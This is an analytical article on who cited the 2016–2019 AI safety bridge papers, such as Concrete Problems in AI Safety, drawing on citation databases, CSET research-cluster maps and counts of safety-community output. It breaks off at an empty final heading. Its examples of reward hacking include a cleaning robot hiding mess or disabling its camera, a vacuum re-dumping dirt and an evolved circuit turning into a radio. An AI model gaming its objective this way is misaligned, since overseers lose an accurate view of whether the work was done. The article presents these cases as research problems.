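# Who cited the AI safety papers of 2016 to 2019, and why

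## The papers, and what a citation count can show

AI safety is the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing unintended harm. Before 2016, much of the writing about systems that might one day become more capable than their makers appeared in books, technical reports from small institutes, and blogs. Between 2016 and 2019, a small group of papers restated some of the concerns in that writing as problems for machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. "Bridge paper" is a convenient name for each of these, since it presented one community's concern to another.

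Later researchers cited the bridge papers often, but it is less clear who those researchers were. They may have been machine learning or robotics researchers with no special interest in safety, or researchers working on robustness (models that fail under deliberate attack or on unfamiliar data) or fairness (bias, discrimination and present social harm). They may also have belonged to the safety community, meaning people whom safety organisations employ or fund, or who say they work on the safety of advanced AI. No known study sorts the citing papers into these groups, so any answer has to rest on indirect evidence. The most obvious evidence of this kind, the citation count, is harder to interpret than it looks.

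### Three papers and their intended readers

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes five research problems related to accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain, and the others at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They released the paper in June 2016 as a preprint, a manuscript put online without waiting for peer review, and Google's publications page still lists it as one, with no journal or conference. The authors wanted readers to run experiments and suggested some for each problem.

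One of the five problems is distribution shift, in which a model learns from one collection of examples and then has to handle inputs of a different kind. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones, and Amodei and colleagues add that it often remains highly confident in its wrong answers. They wanted a model to perform reasonably on the new inputs and to detect when it is performing badly.

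The other four problems are easiest to see in reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, receives an observation from its surroundings, takes an action, and gets back a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. The reward therefore has to reflect everything the designer cares about. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess in an office may earn that reward by covering the mess up or switching off its own vision.

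In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues proposed a way to train an agent without a hand-written reward. People compare pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour, a neural network learns a reward from their choices, and the agent trains on that reward. The method is for tasks whose goal a person can recognise but cannot easily write down. The six authors came from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, and the paper appeared in 2017 at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference.

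Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) started from the same difficulty in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* but took a more theoretical approach. They repeat a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns reward each time it cleans up dirt, so its best strategy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again. They propose a formal game between a human and a robot in which both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. They asked designers to assume that a person who wants a robot to learn will often teach it, rather than do the task as efficiently as possible while the robot watches. All four authors were at Berkeley. They released the paper in June 2016, and it appeared at NIPS that year.

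Earlier safety writing had a different readership. Amodei and colleagues cite Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and several blog posts, including informal pieces by two members of their group. They describe the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in the field, as more philosophical than theirs and as paying little attention to modern machine learning. They complained that the public discussion lacked precision, and argued that people could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligent agents, which invites speculation. The announcements made similar points. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative", and OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) described the problems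 as "very practical".

The authors had some reason for this care. In *Transcript*, a Future of Life Institute podcast with Amodei among the guests, Conn (2016) recalled watching all four White House symposia on AI that summer and noticing how often researchers insisted that talks cover only short-term issues. That is one listener's impression, and the institute has a stake in long-term risk, but it fits how the authors presented their work.

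None of the three papers dropped the older concern. Amodei and colleagues hoped their work would help against both short-term and long-term risks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues claimed long-term implications, citing Bostrom, and short-term uses in self-driving cars and personal assistants. The safety community noticed quickly. Open Philanthropy, a funder with an interest in risks from advanced AI, warmly recommended *Concrete Problems* within days of its release and disclosed that four of the authors were friends and technical advisors.

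The authors also knew one another. Christiano and Amodei co-wrote two of the three papers. *Concrete Problems* thanks Shane Legg, who later co-wrote the paper on human preferences, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. So a citation from this circle is poor evidence that a bridge paper reached anyone new.

### How databases count

To count citations, a database's software collects papers, extracts the reference list from each, matches every reference to a record, and adds up the matches. A citation can go missing if the database lacks the citing paper, has the paper but not its references, or matches a reference to the wrong record. *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (2023), from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, describes a typical modern system, which combines public and proprietary data with text extracted from PDF files. At the time, the system linked more than 200 million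 papers by some 2.4 billion citations.

Three other databases matter here. Google Scholar is a free search engine that indexes almost anything resembling scholarship. Scopus, a subscription service from the publisher Elsevier, covers a selective list of sources. OpenAlex is a free non-profit database that took over much of its data from a discontinued Microsoft project. They differ widely, most of all in how they handle preprints, as their documentation shows (Google Scholar's *Search Help* and *Publisher Support*, Scopus's *What are preprints?* and OpenAlex's *Work object*).

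| Database | Preprints | Versions of one paper | Citations by year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar | Included, with theses, books, reports and patents | Grouped, with their citations pooled | Graph on author profiles; searches can filter by year |
| Semantic Scholar | Included | Draws on Microsoft's data, which merged preprints with published versions | Website filters citing papers by date |
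| Scopus | From 2017 on, and only for authors with published work; no citations to or from them | Separate records with no link | Published articles only |
| OpenAlex | Included | One record with several locations, though duplicates occur | Last ten years only |

*Concrete Problems* fares worst in Scopus because it came out a year before the database's preprint coverage begins and has no published version to which Scopus could attach citations. Scopus still stores mentions of it as raw text. *Inferring the causal effect of journals on citations* (2019) searched Scopus's reference strings for preprint numbers and found about 4.7 million among more than half a billion references. A similar search could recover a count for *Concrete Problems*, but it would not be the figure that Scopus displays.

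Papers that do reach a journal or conference raise a different difficulty. Most authors cite the published version once it exists, but some go on citing the preprint, according to *Inferring the causal effect of journals on citations*. In *How many preprints have actually been printed and why*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) traced a sample of computer science preprints from 2008 to 2017 and found that 66% were published under the same title and another 11% under a different one. Software that matches by title can match the 66% but tends to miss the 11%. The papers on human preferences and on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning kept their titles, so they should be easy to match. *Concrete Problems* is like the remaining quarter or so, for which Lin and colleagues found no published version.

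Merging two records of the same paper can correctly produce a total lower than the sum of their citations. In Google Scholar's example, an author joins a record with 27 citations to one with 4 and gets 30, because one citing paper had listed both versions. But records are sometimes merged by mistake, and *Google Scholar Versions* (2020) traced unusually high counts for some theses to records that had pooled different documents. Totals can also fall, for instance when a website that hosts citing papers goes offline, and corrections to existing records take six months to a year or longer.

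Failing to merge duplicate records can do more damage. Borrego and Urbano (2025) found one *Nature* article split between two OpenAlex records, one with 66,550 citations and the other with 3,729. The journal's own website gave 3,473. They suspect that this case is part of a pattern, but add that nobody has checked systematically. They also report that 64% of OpenAlex records have no references, but that share covers every kind of record in the database, and coverage is better for recent research. Culbert and colleagues, whose results Borrego and Urbano cite, compared 16.8 million recent publications and found 586 million references in OpenAlex against 727 million in Scopus, a shortfall of about a fifth.

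Even when databases match citations to papers correctly, their counts can differ widely because they cover different publications. In *Google Scholar, Microsoft Academic, Scopus, Dimensions, Web of Science, and OpenCitations' COCI* (2020), Martín-Martín, Thelwall and colleagues pooled the citations that six databases had found to 2,515 highly cited documents from 2006. In engineering and computer science, Google Scholar had 88% of the pooled citations and Scopus had 61%. At that ratio, a paper with 880 citations in Google Scholar would have about 610 in Scopus. The sample predates the habit of posting machine learning papers first as preprints, so the gap could well be wider for a paper from 2016.

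Much of Google Scholar's surplus comes from outside journals. The same group's earlier comparison, *Google Scholar, Web of Science, and Scopus* (2018), found that between 48% and 65% of the citations unique to Google Scholar, depending on the field, came from sources such as theses, books, conference papers and unpublished manuscripts. Yet the three databases ranked papers similarly by citation count. The correlation between Google Scholar's counts and those of the other two ran from 0.78 to 0.99, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. It is therefore reasonable to compare two papers within one database, but not to compare one paper's Google Scholar total with another's Scopus total.

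### Two totals for one paper

Even within one database, the total for *Concrete Problems* depends on when somebody looked. A student's blog post gives a Google Scholar count of 3,661. The post describes the paper as nine years old and cites a medical report from August 2025, so the count dates from between that month and the middle of 2026. A 2026 comment on an online forum gives about 5,000, also from Google Scholar.

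A citation count with no date and no named database is of little use, since it could be an old count from an inclusive database or a recent count from a strict one. These two figures come from the same database and have approximate dates, so they can be compared. The paper averaged roughly 400 citations a year over its first nine years, then went from 3,661 to about 5,000 in at most sixteen months. Some of that rise may come from rounding, or from Google Scholar indexing older papers late. Even so, a decade after it came out, the paper seems to have been gaining citations well above its earlier average rate.

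The total can fairly be given as between about 3,700 and 5,000 citations on Google Scholar, from late 2025 to 2026. Listing the readers behind those citations is harder, because Google Scholar shows at most 1,000 results for a query and gives no bulk access to its records. Martín-Martín and colleagues got round the limit by splitting their searches by year and extracting the results with a purpose-built program, but they then had to find much of the missing information about each citing paper elsewhere. This work may be part of the reason that nobody has sorted the citing papers by community.

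### Four kinds of evidence about an audience

Citation totals measure how often later authors mentioned a paper, but not who those authors were or whether they used it. Many citations are made in passing, for example when the paper is one of six listed after a remark that AI systems can fail in surprising ways. Some authors copy references from an earlier bibliography without opening the work, and a paper that has become the customary reference for an idea keeps collecting these copied citations. A few citations are false. Borrego and Urbano recount that Besançon and colleagues examined three journals from one publisher and found that at least 9% of the references registered for the journals' articles did not appear in the articles.

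Raw citation totals don't distinguish heavy use from a passing mention. Semantic Scholar tried to address this with a separate count of a paper's "most influential citations", as reported in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computing professionals. That count helps, but it doesn't show whether a heavy user builds robots or works at a safety institute.

Yearly counts show when a paper was cited, which can rule out some explanations. Code that appeared in 2019, for example, cannot account for citations made in 2017. But yearly counts can also rise because machine learning is growing. If researchers in the field publish three times as many papers as before and an older paper's citations triple, its share of their attention hasn't changed. It is better to compare the paper with others of the same age and subject in the same database. Small differences in date may not matter, because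 a citing paper may have gone online one year and appeared in a conference volume the next. OpenAlex shows only ten years of yearly counts, so the first citations to papers from June 2016 are dropping out of view about now.

Research clusters tell us more about a paper's audience than a citation count does. An algorithm forms them by grouping papers that are closely linked by citations. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used these clusters to find where safety work sits in the wider literature. But clusters group papers by topic rather than by the community a researcher belongs to. If a researcher at a safety organisation publishes a paper on image classifiers, it will probably be grouped with other papers on image classifiers, written by people who have never thought about superintelligence.

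That leaves the citation context, the sentence in which a citing paper mentions the work. The bridge papers provide two examples. Christiano and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems* on their first page, together with Bostrom's book and a piece by Russell, as sources for "recent concerns about misalignment" between human values and the objectives of AI systems. They use the citation to motivate their research, and two of them were citing their own work. *Concrete Problems* in turn cites cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as a possible way to stop an agent from damaging its surroundings, but warns that practical systems are still a long way off. A database records one citation in each case, so only reading the papers shows that the first cites earlier work as a motive and the second as a possible technique.

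Reading citing papers is slow, and any set small enough to read reflects the taste of whoever picked it. The following sections use well-known citing papers from different subfields, and the evidence in each is the sentence around the citation. These papers can show that a certain kind of researcher used a bridge paper in a certain way at least once, but not how common that use was, so they serve as illustrations and not as a basis for percentages.

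## Where citation maps place safety research

For a brief that CSET published in February 2022, Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya searched for AI safety research on a map that sorts tens of millions of articles into research clusters. *Concrete Problems* appeared in a part of the map they had not been searching.

### How the map sorts papers

The map draws on four merged databases of scholarly literature. In *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (2021), Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues explain that they kept about 55 million articles that cite, and are cited by, at least one other article. The Leiden algorithm then divided these articles into groups. It searches for the division with the highest modularity, which is the density of citation links inside the groups minus the density that a random division would produce. The setting they chose gave 224,000 groups with an average of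 468 papers. They then dissolved every group of fewer than 50 papers and moved each of its articles to the remaining cluster with which it shared the most citation links. This left 126,915 clusters.

Rahkovsky and colleagues placed about 96 million articles in one cluster each and about 9 million, all left over from the earlier rounds, in several. *Concrete Problems* has a long reference list and many citations, so it was almost certainly among the 55 million articles the algorithm started with, each of which it put in exactly one cluster.

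One cluster can capture only part of a paper's connections. To check their method, Rahkovsky and colleagues took 1.6 million review articles and measured the share of each review's references that were in the same cluster as the review. The average was about 24%, even though reviews often cover one coherent topic. The share could easily be lower for a paper that covers several topics.

The clusters also come without names, as CSET notes in *Coloring the Map of Science*, so somebody has to look at the papers in a cluster and decide what they have in common.

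### Eight clusters of safety research

Toner and Acharya took their search terms from three summaries of safety work: a blog post by DeepMind's safety researchers, Open Philanthropy's list of example topics for its AI fellowship, and a literature review by Everitt, Lea and Hutter. They therefore started largely from the safety community's own picture of its field. They drew on these summaries to define the categories of robustness, reward learning (using human behaviour or feedback to infer what a system should aim for) and interpretability (the study of how a model works inside).

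Each category had its own keywords, such as "adversarial example", "inverse reinforcement learning" and any word beginning with "explainab". The keywords did not include "distributional shift", one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*, because researchers use the term throughout machine learning.

A cluster qualified if at least 5% of its papers contained a keyword and at least half were AI papers. Forty-two clusters qualified, including ones on spelling correction and electronic health records, so the two researchers screened them by hand. They read 20 to 30 titles from each and cut the list to 13. Then they read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each of those and dropped any cluster in which less than 40% of the papers looked relevant. The five clusters they dropped were all candidates for interpretability. The remaining eight held 15,197 papers.

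| Category | Main content of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, data poisoning, backdoor attacks | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verifying machine learning systems | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Techniques for making models easier to interpret | 3,521 | 86% |
| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
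| Reward learning | Robots that learn from people and work with them | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inverse reinforcement learning, human feedback, demonstrations | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
| Reward learning | People training robots by teaching and feedback | 435 | 62% or 59% |

The shares have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. For two of the reward learning clusters, CSET gives one estimate in the main text and another in an appendix. The difference is trivial for the smaller cluster, but for the larger it is 25 points, or about 340 papers, which CSET does not explain. Part of this gap may come from research on learning from demonstrations, in which a robot watches a person do something and tries to copy it. Toner and Acharya call their decision to include this work borderline, and a stricter reader would have arrived at a lower share. The larger cluster meets the 40% threshold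 on either estimate.

Robustness was the most cohesive category, and adversarial examples dominated it. These are inputs altered to make a model fail. For example, changes too small to see can make an image classifier label a photograph of a school bus "ostrich". The two most cited works, *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (Szegedy and colleagues, 2014) and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow and colleagues, 2015), introduced the idea. The three clusters contain almost nothing from before 2014 and grew fastest from about 2017.

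*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014) had more than twice as many citations as any other interpretability paper. In it, Zeiler and Fergus found a way to display what happens inside an image model. European researchers published almost as much on interpretability as Americans did. CSET suggests that the EU's 2016 data protection law may have helped, since it gave people some claim to an explanation of automated decisions.

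The leading works in reward learning are older still. A 2009 survey of robot learning from demonstration by Argall and colleagues ranks first, followed by two papers on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward behind observed behaviour (Abbeel and Ng, 2004; Ng and Russell, 2000). Toner and Acharya found this category an awkward fit for AI safety. Much of the work had other purposes, such as making robots more responsive to individual users.

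All six of these leading works appeared before 2016, so no bridge paper is among them. This is partly because older papers have had longer to collect citations. But in robustness, the dates also suggest that the field already had its founding papers and a growing literature when *Concrete Problems* came out. The absence of Christiano and colleagues' paper on human preferences is less informative. Its method uses deep reinforcement learning for reward learning, and CSET warns that such work may sit in a general cluster on deep reinforcement learning, outside the eight.

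### An extra cluster on AI risks and futures

Toner and Acharya found *Concrete Problems* outside the eight clusters, in a cluster of 1,268 papers that they described in an appendix on AI risks and futures. This cluster mixes philosophical writing about AI risk and superintelligence with futurism, surveys of public opinion and a small amount of technical safety research. Its most cited work by far is *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), a popular book in which Ray Kurzweil forecast that machine intelligence would surpass human intelligence within a few decades. *Concrete Problems* ranks second, followed by Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and then *Mind Children* (1988), by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

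*Concrete Problems* is oddly placed on the citation map, since it was meant to get away from speculation about superintelligence. CSET contrasts the paper with Kurzweil, whom many AI researchers view with scepticism, and describes it as a paper by AI researchers for AI researchers.

*Concrete Problems* missed the final list because of the philosophy and futurism papers in its cluster. Fewer than half of the cluster's papers counted as AI papers, so it failed the second step of the search, before anyone had judged its relevance. When Toner and Acharya did estimate its relevance, they got 41%, which would have narrowly passed the last step.

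*Concrete Problems* fitted better with the literature on the future of AI than with any single technical cluster. That would happen if many of the papers citing it also cited Bostrom, Kurzweil or one another. The paper's own reference to *Superintelligence* also contributed, since links count in both directions, but a reference list is short compared with years of incoming citations. So by the time CSET drew its map, a fair number of people writing about the future of AI had cited the paper.

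A citation map can group a paper with a field that supplies only a minority of its citations. Suppose that 1,000 papers cite a work, 250 of them about AI futures and 150 from each of five technical subfields. The algorithm will probably put the work with AI futures, even though three quarters of its citations come from technical papers. *Concrete Problems* is unusually prone to this because it describes five separate problems, each with its own specialists, whereas a paper about only adversarial examples draws most of its citations from one group.

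The ranking within the cluster doesn't help either, because it can include citations from papers outside the cluster. The article by Goodfellow and colleagues had more than 6,000 citations, while the three robustness clusters together held 6,154 papers. Unless nearly all of those papers cited it, a good share of its citations came from other parts of the map. The same may be true of *Concrete Problems*, so its second place among works on AI futures could depend heavily on citations from papers about other subjects.

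The placement is also several years old. CSET overhauled the map in August 2021, after Toner and Acharya had identified their clusters but before they published, and the original cluster no longer exists in the same form. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project, now maintains the map and has since changed the method. According to ETO's *Documentation*, papers are now clustered by how similar their titles and abstracts are, as well as by citations. A paper whose abstract is about accidents in machine learning systems might well be grouped with more technical papers today.

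### How the definition changes the numbers

The eight clusters contained 15,197 papers, less than 1% of the more than 1.9 million papers in all clusters where most papers were about AI. Searching for different terms gives a much larger field. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* reports that when Toney and Probasco searched the same map for "trustworthy AI", they found eighteen clusters with 29,858 articles from five years alone.

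ETO's own count of safety research is larger still. *The state of global AI safety research* gives about 30,000 safety articles for 2017 to 2022, with an average of 33 citations each, compared with 16 for the average AI article. The next edition, *Still a drop in the bucket*, gives about 45,000 safety articles for 2018 to 2023, with an average of 28 citations, again compared with 16. Safety was about 2% of AI research in both periods. The higher citation averages could mean that safety research has an audience well beyond its own small community.

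ETO's *How we define AI safety* defines the term broadly, as research on making AI systems do their intended job in real-world conditions with minimal adverse side effects. This includes adversarial examples, explainability, bias, testing and a good deal of work on how people interact with AI. Many researchers in these areas would not describe themselves as working on the safety of advanced AI. Some of ETO's most prominent clusters were about algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning. The high average therefore shows that research on reliable and fair systems in general is well cited, and the safety community's papers are a small part of that research.

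*Concrete Problems* might not meet ETO's definition, which ordinarily excludes research agendas. Papers that mainly reframe a problem or set out questions for later work are also less likely to count, and *Concrete Problems* fits that description. The actual sorting is less strict, because ETO trained a classifier to imitate its staff's judgements, partly through keywords, and acknowledges some false positives.

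A small number of highly cited papers also pull the average up. ETO's newest data, for 2019 to 2024, include 11,829 safety articles with at least one American author, which average 48.1 citations. Of these, 1,643 are in ETO's most-cited group, the top tenth of each year's safety articles worldwide, and they average 235.3. These figures imply that about 14% of the American articles hold roughly two thirds of the citations, so a typical safety article has far fewer citations than the average suggests.

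Earlier counts had the same difficulty defining the field's boundaries. A 2020 keyword-based literature survey reported a significant increase in AI safety research since 2015, and its list of open technical issues included explainability alongside value alignment, the problem of giving AI systems human values. Such counts depend on which papers use the chosen keywords. Still, if activity was already rising in 2015, the bridge papers joined an existing trend.

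### How large the safety community was

To estimate how many citations the safety community could have supplied, we need a count of its own papers. The most careful count for the relevant years is a bibliographic database from 2020, which its compilers built as a side project to help donors compare safety organisations. They tried to list every formal work that 17 such organisations produced from 2016 to 2020, including preprints, conference papers, journal articles and books. The database contains about 360 works. The 17 organisations include OpenAI, DeepMind, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and CSET itself. A work usually counts as an organisation's if an author lists the organisation as an affiliation or the paper acknowledges its funding.

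The database includes work that responds directly to the challenge of making transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly, go well, and that adds something of substance. It excludes work that researchers would probably have written without that concern. A paper need not mention transformative AI, because the compilers did not want to penalise people who avoided the subject for the sake of appearances. These criteria make the database a much better guide to the community than a keyword search, but applying them requires guessing at researchers' motives, and a critic soon objected to the omission of some robustness papers.

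The compilers also added about 570 other items, including blog posts, works from before 2016 and papers from outside the 17 organisations, without trying to be complete. Of their 92 formal papers on technical safety from 2019, 73 came from safety organisations. That share is probably too high, since papers from elsewhere were harder to find.

Members of this community often write together. Doctoral students in the social sciences recently drew a co-authorship network from 200 safety papers published from 2015 to 2025, including *Concrete Problems*, with 1,815 authors. More than 95% of the authors belonged to one connected network. Fewer than a tenth had more than one affiliation across the papers, but they held over 60% of the positions in the top quarter for linking others together, and most of them had moved between universities and companies in mid-career. The students chose the papers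 by hand, partly from reading lists that safety researchers recommend, so one would expect roughly this kind of tightly connected group. The 200 papers are also a small number compared with the thousands that cite *Concrete Problems*. In a larger sample of 6,442 papers from safety and ethics, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) reports that 83.1% of collaboration stays within one of the two fields.

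Safety research has since spread beyond the organisations that once produced most of it. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, by title and abstract. Its definition of safety was narrow, centred on advanced models and misalignment, with separate categories for fairness and for the reliability of other systems.

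| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, got similar results from 69,290 papers at ten conferences, including some on language processing and AI ethics. The share there rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Silva also used language models and a narrow definition, so the two counts could have the same mistakes, but they agree closely on the size and timing of the growth.

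The same 2026 project searched the full text of the safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found a link for 5 of the 9 papers from 2019 and 150 of 954 from 2026, or about 16%. It could not retrieve the full text of the other 45 papers from 2026, which had changed their titles before publication. With only nine papers in 2019, one more or one fewer linked paper would change that year's share by 11 points, and the search misses an estimated 10% of affiliations. Neither problem is large enough to reverse the fall in the share of linked papers. The tracked organisations and funders supported far more papers in 2026 than in 2019, but most of the growth came from researchers with no visible tie to them.

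The community's papers account for at most roughly a quarter of the 3,661 citations of *Concrete Problems*, the lower of the two Google Scholar totals. The 2020 database has about 360 works from safety organisations, and the conference project found about 600 papers with a link to a tracked organisation or funder. Together that is fewer than 1,000 papers, even if none appears in both, and the estimate assumes that all of them cited *Concrete Problems*.

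The ceiling leaves out a lot of work, because neither source covers preprints, workshop papers and journal articles from after 2020, and safety researchers publish many of these. The community could account for half of the 3,661 citations only if every paper already counted cited *Concrete Problems* and about 870 of the uncounted ones did too. That is possible, but it assumes that safety researchers almost always cite *Concrete Problems*. More likely, over half of the citations came from people who were neither at the safety organisations nor funded by them.

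## Concrete Problems in AI Safety: a research agenda cited by many subfields

Researchers outside the safety organisations had several reasons to cite *Concrete Problems*, because it connects each of its five problems to existing research. An engineer training robot helicopters and a researcher building medical classifiers could each find a passage about a problem they faced.

### The five problems and the research behind them

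Amodei and colleagues sort five problems by where a design goes wrong. A designer may give the system the wrong objective, which can lead to side effects or reward hacking. A designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often (scalable oversight). Even with the right objective, the system may do harm while it is trying things out (safe exploration) or because its training did not prepare it for the conditions it meets (distribution shift). The paper illustrates all five problems with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

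| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do | Earlier work that the authors cite |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way through | "Low impact" agents, reachability analysis, measures of an agent's influence |
| Reward hacking | Pour bleach down the drain because its reward depends on how much bleach it uses | Theory of agents that tamper with their rewards, online advertising, economics |
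| Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone with the sweet wrappers because nobody can check every item | Active reward learning, distant supervision, hierarchical reinforcement learning |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying out ways to mop | Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, learning from demonstrations, robust control |
| Distribution shift | Use harsh chemicals in an office because they worked on a factory floor | Anomaly detection, transfer learning, econometrics |

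Safe exploration and distribution shift already had large literatures in 2016. Amodei and colleagues call safe exploration arguably the most studied of their five problems and refer readers to two existing reviews. They found much less work on side effects and reward hacking, so they tried to define those problems and offered ideas that they call preliminary. This difference should affect why researchers cite *Concrete Problems*. Those in an established area can build on earlier technical work and probably cite the paper mainly to explain why the area matters. Those starting on side effects may cite it to define the problem.

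The hard part of the side effects problem is defining a side effect. A designer could penalise an office robot for any difference between the office now and at the start, but the robot would then try to stop people from changing anything. The designer could instead compare the office with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. This is better, though doing nothing can cause damage if the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box.

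Another idea is to penalise influence, using an information-theoretic measure called empowerment, the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about the future state of its surroundings. Amodei and colleagues explain why this doesn't quite work. A button that cuts power to a million houses gives an agent only one bit of empowerment, since the agent can either press it or not. If somebody writes down everything the agent does, its empowerment is at the maximum, even if it has little effect on anything else.

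"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" collected cases of reward hacking from fields that rarely cite one another. Engineers once used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would keep time, and the algorithm produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. An advertising system that shows popular adverts in larger type will make them more popular still, until a brief burst of clicks becomes permanent dominance. Economists use the name Goodhart's law for a related effect, in which a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target.

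Amodei and colleagues argue that these cases have general causes and are not just separate mistakes by careless designers. For example, a robot can only judge the office through its camera, so its reward depends on what it sees, not how clean the office is. If they are right, reward hacking is a suitable topic for machine learning research. The existing work was mostly theoretical, and they called for experiments that would provoke the behaviour and test remedies.

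"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" made a more definite proposal for scalable oversight, called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward in only a small share of episodes, say 10%, but its final score depends on all of them. It has to work out the missing rewards, perhaps by training a model to predict them. The paper suggested testing this on Atari games, with an agent that could ask for its score on a handful of well-chosen frames. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" took a similar approach the following year.

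Safe exploration is a problem because reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and some errors are permanent. An agent that explores at random in a video game loses a few points, while a helicopter that does so may hit the ground. Engineers often add a fixed rule, such as gaining altitude whenever the ground is close, but they have to foresee every danger. Researchers had proposed more general methods, such as letting an agent explore freely only in states from which it can recover. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" called for a varied set of test environments containing dangers that a careful agent could predict.

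For distribution shift, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reviews several statistical methods and their assumptions. One method assumes that the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for any given input stays the same. It gives each training example the weight q(x)/p(x), where p(x) is how common an input x is in training and q(x) is how common it is in use, so that the training data resembles the new conditions. If p and q differ a lot, a few examples get enormous weights and the estimates become unreliable. No one can test the assumption without knowing the right answers under the new conditions. For these reasons, the paper also considers models that recognise their own failures, which already interested researchers on uncertainty.

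### Two early citations from uncertainty research

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) came out four months after *Concrete Problems* and cites it twice in its opening paragraph. The first citation, alongside Goodfellow and colleagues' article on adversarial examples, supports the point that classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. The second, to *Concrete Problems* alone, supports the statement that estimating when a model is in error "is of great concern to AI Safety". Both citations motivate the research rather than supply a method.

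Their own method is simple. A classifier typically ends by turning its scores into probabilities that add up to one, and Hendrycks and Gimpel treat a low top probability as a warning. The top probability is misleading if taken literally. A classifier trained on handwritten digits gave images of random noise an average top probability of 91%, though it usually gave real digits a higher one. Given one real digit and one noise image, the method would pick out the noise 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It worked less well when the unfamiliar material resembled the training data. With a model trained on newspaper text, it distinguished words in newspapers from words in blogs only 61% of the time.

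The experiments resemble ones that Amodei and colleagues had proposed. They had wanted a single method that could estimate its own reliability on speech recognition, sentiment analysis and computer vision, and Hendrycks and Gimpel tested theirs in all three areas. The overlap may be a coincidence, because all three are popular areas for testing machine learning systems.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell addressed the same problem in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, released in December 2016. They warn in their opening paragraph that overconfident wrong predictions "can be harmful or offensive" and cite a source. The source is almost certainly Amodei and colleagues, who had used the same words about the same kind of error. Here too, the citation is there to show why the research matters.

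A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks, five by default, trained on the same task from different random starting points. Averaging their predictions lowers confidence where the networks disagree, which they tend to do on unfamiliar inputs. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this gave uncertainty estimates as good as or better than those of more complicated methods.

One of their results also bears on an open question in *Concrete Problems*. Amodei and colleagues thought it worth investigating whether bootstrapping, which trains each network on a different random sample of the data, could help predict how a model would perform on new kinds of input. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues got worse results with bootstrapping than with training every network on all the data. They don't connect this test with *Concrete Problems*, however, and random sampling was already a familiar way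 to build ensembles.

The affiliations on the two papers are a poor guide to why they cite "Concrete Problems". Lakshminarayanan and his co-authors worked at DeepMind, which counts as a safety organisation in the 2020 bibliographic database, yet they introduce their work with general concerns about unreliable predictions. Hendrycks and Gimpel list Berkeley and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, but name AI safety as a reason for their research. Sorting the citing papers by employer would therefore place only the less safety-minded of the two in the safety community.

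The people who compiled the database had the same difficulty. In the discussion below the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, one of them called Hendrycks's papers "very borderline" because researchers would probably have written them even if nobody had worried about advanced AI. A critic replied that most of the included papers from DeepMind and from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI would fail that test too. The compiler partly agreed and said many of DeepMind's robustness papers should probably be removed too.

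### How many citations the safety community could have supplied by 2020

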